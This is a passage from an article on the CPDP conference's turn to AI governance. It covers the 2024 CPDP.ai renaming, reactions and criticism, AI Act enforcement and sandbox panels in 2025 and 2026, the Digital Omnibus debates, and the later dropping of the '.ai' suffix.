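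Much of the 2025 speech was about cooperation between regulators, which had been his second scenario. His office had relaunched the Digital Clearinghouse, a forum for authorities from different fields, and had set up a network of AI contacts in the EU's institutions, though the Act does not require one. He still gave data protection a special place, describing it as often the "first line of defense" for other rights wherever AI systems use personal data. On the website that carries the EDPS's *International Organisations Workshop 2026* (2026), his institution now calls itself the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". Like the organisers of CPDP.ai, it has added AI to its title and kept data protection first.

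### Partners, speakers and committee members

Nobody else seems to have responded to the name at such length. eLaw, Leiden University's law and technology group, took it as a way to draw attention to AI regulation "beyond privacy". The group was pleased with the conference, where it had organised a panel on AI in recruitment and brought its master's students. The Future of Privacy Forum called the event successful and its discussions challenging. Its account describes the interplay between data protection and AI governance, so the subtitle, "From Data Protection to Governance of Artificial Intelligence", may just be a neat phrase rather than a claim that the conference was leaving one subject for the other.

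The University of Copenhagen's *New Blog Post about the CPDP.ai Conference* (2024) is also favourable. The organisers had invited the university's Centre for Privacy Studies, which researches the history of privacy, to host a workshop, listed in the programme as "Artificial Intelligence and Privacy: Causes for Concern?" (CPDP, 2024). The delegation wrote that it came home with plenty to think about and more eager to connect past and present ideas of privacy.

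In an interview published by Oxford University Press, *Data protection, the LED, and the evolving landscape of AI governance* (2024), the law professor Eleni Kosta found it "interesting that the conference is opening up" to AI. She described AI and data protection as closely related but not overlapping, presumably meaning that they are not the same thing. Taken literally, her claim goes further than Wiewiórowski's and is hard to defend, because one hiring tool can come under both laws. Kosta and Franziska Boehm, who was interviewed with her, both sat on CPDP's scientific committee. Boehm did not object to the theme but wanted more critical voices on police use of AI. She said people on a panel about Europol had argued that everyone should agree on using more of it, and she was not sure that everyone should.

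Others kept using the old name. Utrecht University's *Blog post* (2024), about an edition at which its staff moderated two panels, calls the event the "Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference". Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *5 trends in AI Governance from the 2024 CPDP conference* (2024) also uses the old name, even though its subject is AI governance. Neither gives a reason, but the most likely one is habit, as people had been using the old name for 17 years.

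These accounts are a poor guide to what most attendees thought. Nearly all come from people who spoke, ran a session or sat on a committee, and institutions rarely criticize a conference when reporting on their own attendance. CPDP does not appear to have published a survey of attendees.

### Criticism of CPDP on other grounds

No campaign group, scholar or trade journalist seems to have published an objection to the name or the AI theme. CPDP's critics have focused on its sponsors and its handling of controversial panels.

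Objections to CPDP's sponsors long predate its turn to AI governance. In *Why I’m not speaking at CPDP*, the designer and campaigner Aral Balkan turned down a place on a panel with Martin Schulz. Schulz was then president of the European Parliament, so this happened no later than January 2017. Balkan was willing to debate with Palantir, Google and Facebook, but he objected to their sponsorship of a privacy conference because it lent respectability to companies that, in his view, make their money by eroding privacy. The same argument would apply to AI companies that sponsor a conference on governing AI, but nobody appears to have made it about the 2024 edition.

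The role of sponsors came up again in late 2025. For the 2026 edition, the organisers had stopped letting sponsors organise panels and instead offered panel organisers a "Speaker Pool" of experts from the sponsoring organisations. In a statement for CPDP (2025), Paul De Hert acknowledged that some panel organisers liked the pool, while others feared it would make the conference look less independent or were unsure how much say sponsors now had. CPDP then clarified that using the pool was optional. De Hert did not connect the dispute with AI.

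The sharpest protest concerned Gaza. In a joint statement published by Access Now (2025), Amnesty International and other groups accused CPDP of trying to muzzle two panels at the 2025 edition. They wrote that the organisers had advised the panels to remove the word "genocide" from their titles and descriptions, then attached a disclaimer to both panels and withdrew it when the panels objected. The statement does not mention the conference's name or its AI theme. Some of CPDP's regular participants were willing to criticise it in public, so their silence about the renaming is weak evidence that it did not trouble them much. But people who disliked the new direction could have stayed away.

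## The 2025 and 2026 editions: the AI debate continues and the name recedes

The conference was still called CPDP.ai for its 18th edition, held from 21 to 23 May 2025, but was CPDP again by its 19th edition, held from 19 to 22 May 2026. AI stayed on the programme in both years but took up less of it than in 2024, and much of the discussion moved from what the AI Act should require to how to apply it.

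### 2025: "The World is Watching"

The 2025 theme was Europe's digital laws and their effect on the rest of the world. Many countries had modelled their data protection laws on the GDPR, and the title could be read as a boast or a warning. De Hert leaned towards the warning in his opening speech. Linkomies (2025), in *CPDP conference debates AI though a privacy lens*, written for the publisher Privacy Laws & Business, reports that De Hert thought data laws had multiplied worldwide but that other developments overshadowed this. He said Europe had become very confident in its ability to regulate and needed to reflect now that the EU was talking about deregulation. Linkomies thought the edition gave a good insight into how fast AI was developing and what privacy professionals had to do about it.

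Several panels covered developments outside Europe: AI governance in Africa, the use of AI by Latin American courts and Japan's review of its data protection law. The American think tank TechFreedom ran a workshop on what President Trump wanted and why Europe was losing a "new digital cold war".

By the same title count used for 2023 and 2024, 30 of the 84 panels in the timetable from CPDP (2025) were AI panels, or 36%. Including two more titles that contain "GPAI" (general-purpose AI) would raise the share to 38%. CPDP's online *Schedule* lists a panel on AI training where this timetable lists one on violent nihilism, which makes little difference to the share. The share had risen from 16% in 2023 to 60% in 2024, so about half of that increase was reversed in 2025. Some fall was likely, because the 2024 call for panels had centred on AI.

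### Applying the AI Act

Seven of the 30 titles name the AI Act, and many of the questions were now practical. Microsoft's 2024 panel had asked which models should count as posing systemic risk, and its 2025 panel discussed how to assess and reduce those risks under the code of practice for general-purpose models. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law asked how detailed a summary of training data had to be. Another panel asked whether the AI Office would enforce the rules on general-purpose models too heavily or protect people too little.

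The role of data protection authorities under the AI Act was still unsettled. In CPDP's *Governing AI in Europe*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked what part they would play in enforcing it and invited a director of the Belgian authority to answer. The same afternoon, the EDPS ran a panel on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. CPDP's *Navigating the Interface Between the AI Act and GDPR* lists the panel's questions, including how experience with the GDPR could help with the AI Act and how businesses were complying with both. The speakers included people from both kinds of institution that might end up supervising AI: an adviser to Hamburg's data protection commissioner and the head of the agency Spain had created for the job.

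Speakers at CPDP's own panel on EU digital regulation, summarised by rapporteurs in CPDP (2025), partly answered the 2024 question of whether lawmakers had learned anything from the GDPR. Karolina Mojzesowicz, from the Commission's justice department, said that the newer laws, including the AI Act, were now based on core ideas of the GDPR. She conceded that cross-border enforcement of the GDPR was still slow, but said that newer laws such as the Digital Markets Act set procedural deadlines to avoid similar delays. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said the Board had drafted its recent opinions on AI training data and on "consent or pay" with competition and consumer regulators. This cooperation was close to Wiewiórowski's second scenario.

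Regulatory sandboxes are a small test of that cooperation, because a company brings one product to several regulators at once. The AI Act then required every member state to have at least one by August 2026, and data protection authorities had to take part where a product used personal data. Speakers on a panel run by FARI, a Brussels AI institute, foresaw several difficulties:

- Sam Jungyun Choi, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, said large companies were often reluctant to engage directly with regulators because of the legal risk. It was also frustrating to finish a sandbox and then discover separate obligations under data protection law.
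- Thiago Moraes of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that sandboxes rarely exempt anyone from the law. The main reward is guidance, along with more credibility with investors. He described a Dutch plan for a single desk that would pass each case to the right regulators.
- Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, which had mapped more than 150 sandboxes worldwide, asked whether other member states would recognise the result of a sandbox in one of them.

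Tomlinson's question matters most to small companies. If the answer is no, a start-up that wants to sell in ten countries might have to convince ten sets of authorities, and the sandbox would have saved it very little.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights organised a panel on assessing the risks of AI to people's rights. Hanne Juncher spoke for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe's *Computers, Privacy, and Data Protection (CPDP) Conference 2025* (2025), she presented its convention on AI and HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe also writes that the convention makes providers of high-risk systems manage risks and makes some users carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These look like the duties in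 the AI Act, but the convention binds governments, which must take measures against such risks and have considerable freedom in choosing them. A method such as HUDERIA is therefore most useful in countries that sign the convention but have no equivalent of the AI Act.

### 2026: ten years of the GDPR

The 2026 theme was "Competing Visions, Shared Futures". In their text, which eucrim's *CPDP 19th International Conference* reproduces, the organisers describe competing visions in legislation, trade disputes, digital sovereignty and the use of data in war. The term "digital sovereignty" has no agreed definition, but people mostly use it to mean depending less on foreign, especially American, technology. The organisers wrote that the conference would use disagreement as a democratic strength rather than try to remove it.

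In the foreword to CPDP's conference magazine, *Competing Visions, Shared Futures* (2026), De Hert, Vandenbussche, Jonas Breuer and Barbara Lazarotto apply this to data protection. They note that ten years have passed since the EU adopted the GDPR. They describe "simplification" as pressure to ease the regulatory burden in the name of competitiveness and innovation, and ask all sides to engage with it seriously. They take no position on any particular change.

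The pressure had taken the form of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend several laws at once, which the Commission presented in two parts in November 2025. The part on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and gave the AI Office more power, became law in July 2026, two months after the conference. The part that would change the GDPR was still a proposal when CPDP met.

Its most disputed change concerns the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, whether information is personal would depend on who holds it. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the records to a software company that cannot realistically identify the patients. The records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the company, which could use them without following the GDPR. The Commission also wanted to confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate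 interests", a lawful ground that does not require consent, to develop and run AI systems. Both changes would make it easier to train AI on information about people.

The European Data Protection Board held a panel on the proposal on the first day. CPDP (2026) reports that the Board supports simplification, but not at the expense of people's rights, and that the new definition was the most problematic issue. Jan Kostijn Dieben, from a member state's representation to the EU, compared simplification to pruning a tree by removing unneeded branches and leaving the roots alone. Agustín Reyna of BEUC replied that the Commission was cutting the roots. The Commission had based the new definition on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, and Reyna thought it wrong to generalise from a single case that depended on its own facts, especially without a proper evaluation.

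Victoria de Posson of the European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, welcomed the attempt to clarify the definition of personal data. She said her members could not work with 27 national versions. She has a point, but the Commission's text would only partly remove the inconsistency. Every country would have the same wording, but the same file could be personal data in one company and not in another, and regulators would have to establish whether each company could identify the people in it.

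Other parts of the proposal divided people less predictably. The Commission wanted to let browsers and other software send people's privacy choices to websites automatically, so that people would not have to answer a banner on every site. Felix Mikolasch of noyb called this a good first approach in a session summarised by CPDP (2026). Participants in another workshop tried to rewrite the relevant article.

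Six Silberman of the University of Oxford warned that new legal proposals might restrict people's right to see their own data. Silberman described how Uber drivers in Britain had used this right to obtain their records and then pooled them. The combined data showed that their pay was falling, although the company claimed otherwise. The Omnibus would let organisations refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, and a company could argue that a dispute over pay is such a purpose.

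### What dominated in 2026

The organisers count 81 panels and 47 workshops in the recap by CPDP (2026), a total of 128 sessions. Digital Watch's *Europe’s digital crossroads* (2026) puts the number of panels at about 150 and sorts them by subject:

| Subject | Sessions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection | 33 |
| AI | 26 |
| Digital Omnibus | 12 |
| Digital sovereignty | 10 |
| Protection of children | 7 |

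These figures are not comparable with the counts of titles for earlier years, because the subjects overlap and Digital Watch had to choose between them. A session on the Omnibus, for example, could easily be about the AI Act. Still, 26 is a fifth of the organisers' total, and even if all 26 were among the 81 panels, AI's share would be 32%, a little below the 2025 figure. AI's share had probably fallen somewhat further, but AI was still the second-largest subject.

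The changes to existing laws are also prominent in other accounts. Tech Policy Press' *Taking the Temperature of Tech Policy Debates in Brussels at CPDP* (2026), a podcast of 31 May, names the Omnibus, sovereignty, researchers' access to platform data and children's safety among the dominant debates. In *CPDP Conference 2026* (2026), the French higher education institution Cnam expects the key lesson to be the need for "bridges" within and between regulations. It cites panels on fundamental rights impact assessments, where speakers wanted to use the overlap with other assessments.

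Children's safety had its own track for the first time. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights presented a survey which found that 74% of EU residents supported age limits on social media. Two specialists interviewed in the magazine, Owen Bennett, formerly of the British regulator Ofcom, and Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, opposed banning children from social media. De Brouwer also saw EU policy moving towards compulsory age checks for AI tools and messaging services. There were also tracks for data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside organisations, and for IT security, but none for AI.

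### The AI sessions of 2026

By 2026, regulators could report on real sandboxes, and some of the difficulties foreseen a year earlier had appeared. On a panel run by the EDPS, Aleida Alcaide of Spain's digital ministry described a pilot with twelve high-risk systems, in fields such as medical devices, employment and biometrics. Companies received training, drew up action plans and then assessed themselves. The guidance had taken about eighteen months to write. The companies responded well, but taking part used a lot of start-ups' resources because it required both lawyers and engineers. The companies particularly wanted to know how the AI Act and data protection law interact.

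Yvonne Finger of the German Federal Network Agency said that cooperation with the federal data protection authority had gone well, while dealing with the medical authorities had been slow and difficult. She also said that market surveillance authorities' lack of AI expertise was a major challenge. Her account is one practical argument for involving data protection authorities, though it does not show that they have enough expertise themselves.

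Alessandro Mantelero, one of the law professors honoured in 2024, asked whether so much experimenting would lead to conflicting interpretations of the Act. Antonino Rotolo of the University of Bologna answered that many of the duties were unclear in practice and that regulators could find out how they interact only by working with companies. David Dab of Microsoft said the GDPR had created similar uncertainties, some of which remain. Neither answer rules out conflicting interpretations, and Dab's suggests that the risk could last a decade.

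A workshop on policing showed how hard it can be to decide which law applies. Participants worked on a hypothetical case in which a police force builds a tool to find human traffickers, training it on social media posts, police files and criminal convictions. A private company later helps extend the tool to give individuals risk scores. Participants disagreed most about the development stage. Juraj Sajfert of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argued that the GDPR applies until the police start using the tool, and that the Law Enforcement Directive, the separate EU law on police use of personal data, applies from then on. Others thought the directive should apply from the start because the tool always had a policing purpose.

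Participants also debated whether, under the AI Act, the risk scores made the tool a lawful high-risk system or a banned form of crime prediction, and whether the ministry or the company was its "provider" and so had the duties of that role. One suggested that the law needed a concept of joint providers, like joint responsibility in data protection law. The workshop's most consistent conclusion was that complying with both sets of rules would not be enough, because the police also need a specific basis in criminal procedure law, which is often missing. Several participants said that police in EU countries were already using comparable tools.

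Digital Watch describes research on how to erase a person's data from a trained model, a problem that had come up in 2024. Stephanie von Maltzan proposed keeping two copies of the model. The public uses one, while the developer applies unlearning to the other, the "shadow" copy, to remove the data covered by each valid request. At the next scheduled update, the shadow copy replaces the public one. This would spare the developer from altering a model in constant use. However, people would have to wait for the update, and the scheme depends on successful unlearning, which is difficult in large models because the data points affect one another.

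Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy questioned the focus on individuals altogether. She argued that machine learning connects people's data, so one person's decision about their own data can affect others. LSTS had raised a similar difficulty in its call for the 2020 edition. Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University suggested that users could gain bargaining power by collectively withholding or changing their data. Kristina Zenner of Germany's federal data protection authority accepted collective methods as an addition to individual rights but not as a replacement, partly because powerful companies could come to dominate these methods.

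Leonardo Cervera Navas, secretary general of the EDPS and a long-standing CPDP insider, said in 2026 that the conference had gradually widened its focus from data protection to AI and digital governance. Dara Hallinan, who was stepping back that year after about 15 years on the programming team, called AI the dominant technological theme of the last three or four editions. He said the topics largely follow major laws and new technologies, moving from the drafting of the GDPR to its interpretation and later to newer proposals and AI. By his account, AI became prominent before the 2024 renaming and independently of it. Hallinan also said that CPDP was "still essentially the same conference" as when he joined.

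### The name after 2025

CPDP (2025) announced in its recap of the 2025 edition that the next edition "of CPDP.ai" would take place from 19 to 22 May 2026. The dates did not change, but the 2026 magazine uses "CPDP Conference 2026" throughout, and its cover spells out the name as "Computers, Privacy and Data Protection", without artificial intelligence. The foreword does not mention AI. The suffix still appears on the map of the site, which labels two buildings "CPDP.ai main venue".

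The artist Simon Denny made the cover partly with AI, prompting several American commercial models with Italian Futurist imagery and the logo of a venture capital firm.

The next edition will also omit the ".ai" suffix. CPDP (2026) announces "CPDP Conference 2027" for 8 to 11 March, with the theme "What We Owe the Future". It will be the 20th edition, and early-career researchers will help put together the programme. In describing the theme, the organisers ask which principles must endure and which protections nobody should bargain away, but they do not mention AI. They give no reason in the magazine, the 2026 recap or the 2027 announcement for dropping the suffix.

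The conference's book series, which CPDP has published since 2009 with chapters by academics and practitioners, has continued to cover AI. Volume 17, from the 2024 edition, covers subjects including the governance of AI, the AI Act, standards and deepfakes. For volume 19, linked to the 2026 edition, the organisers have invited chapters under the title "Data Protection, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence: Competing Visions, Shared Futures".
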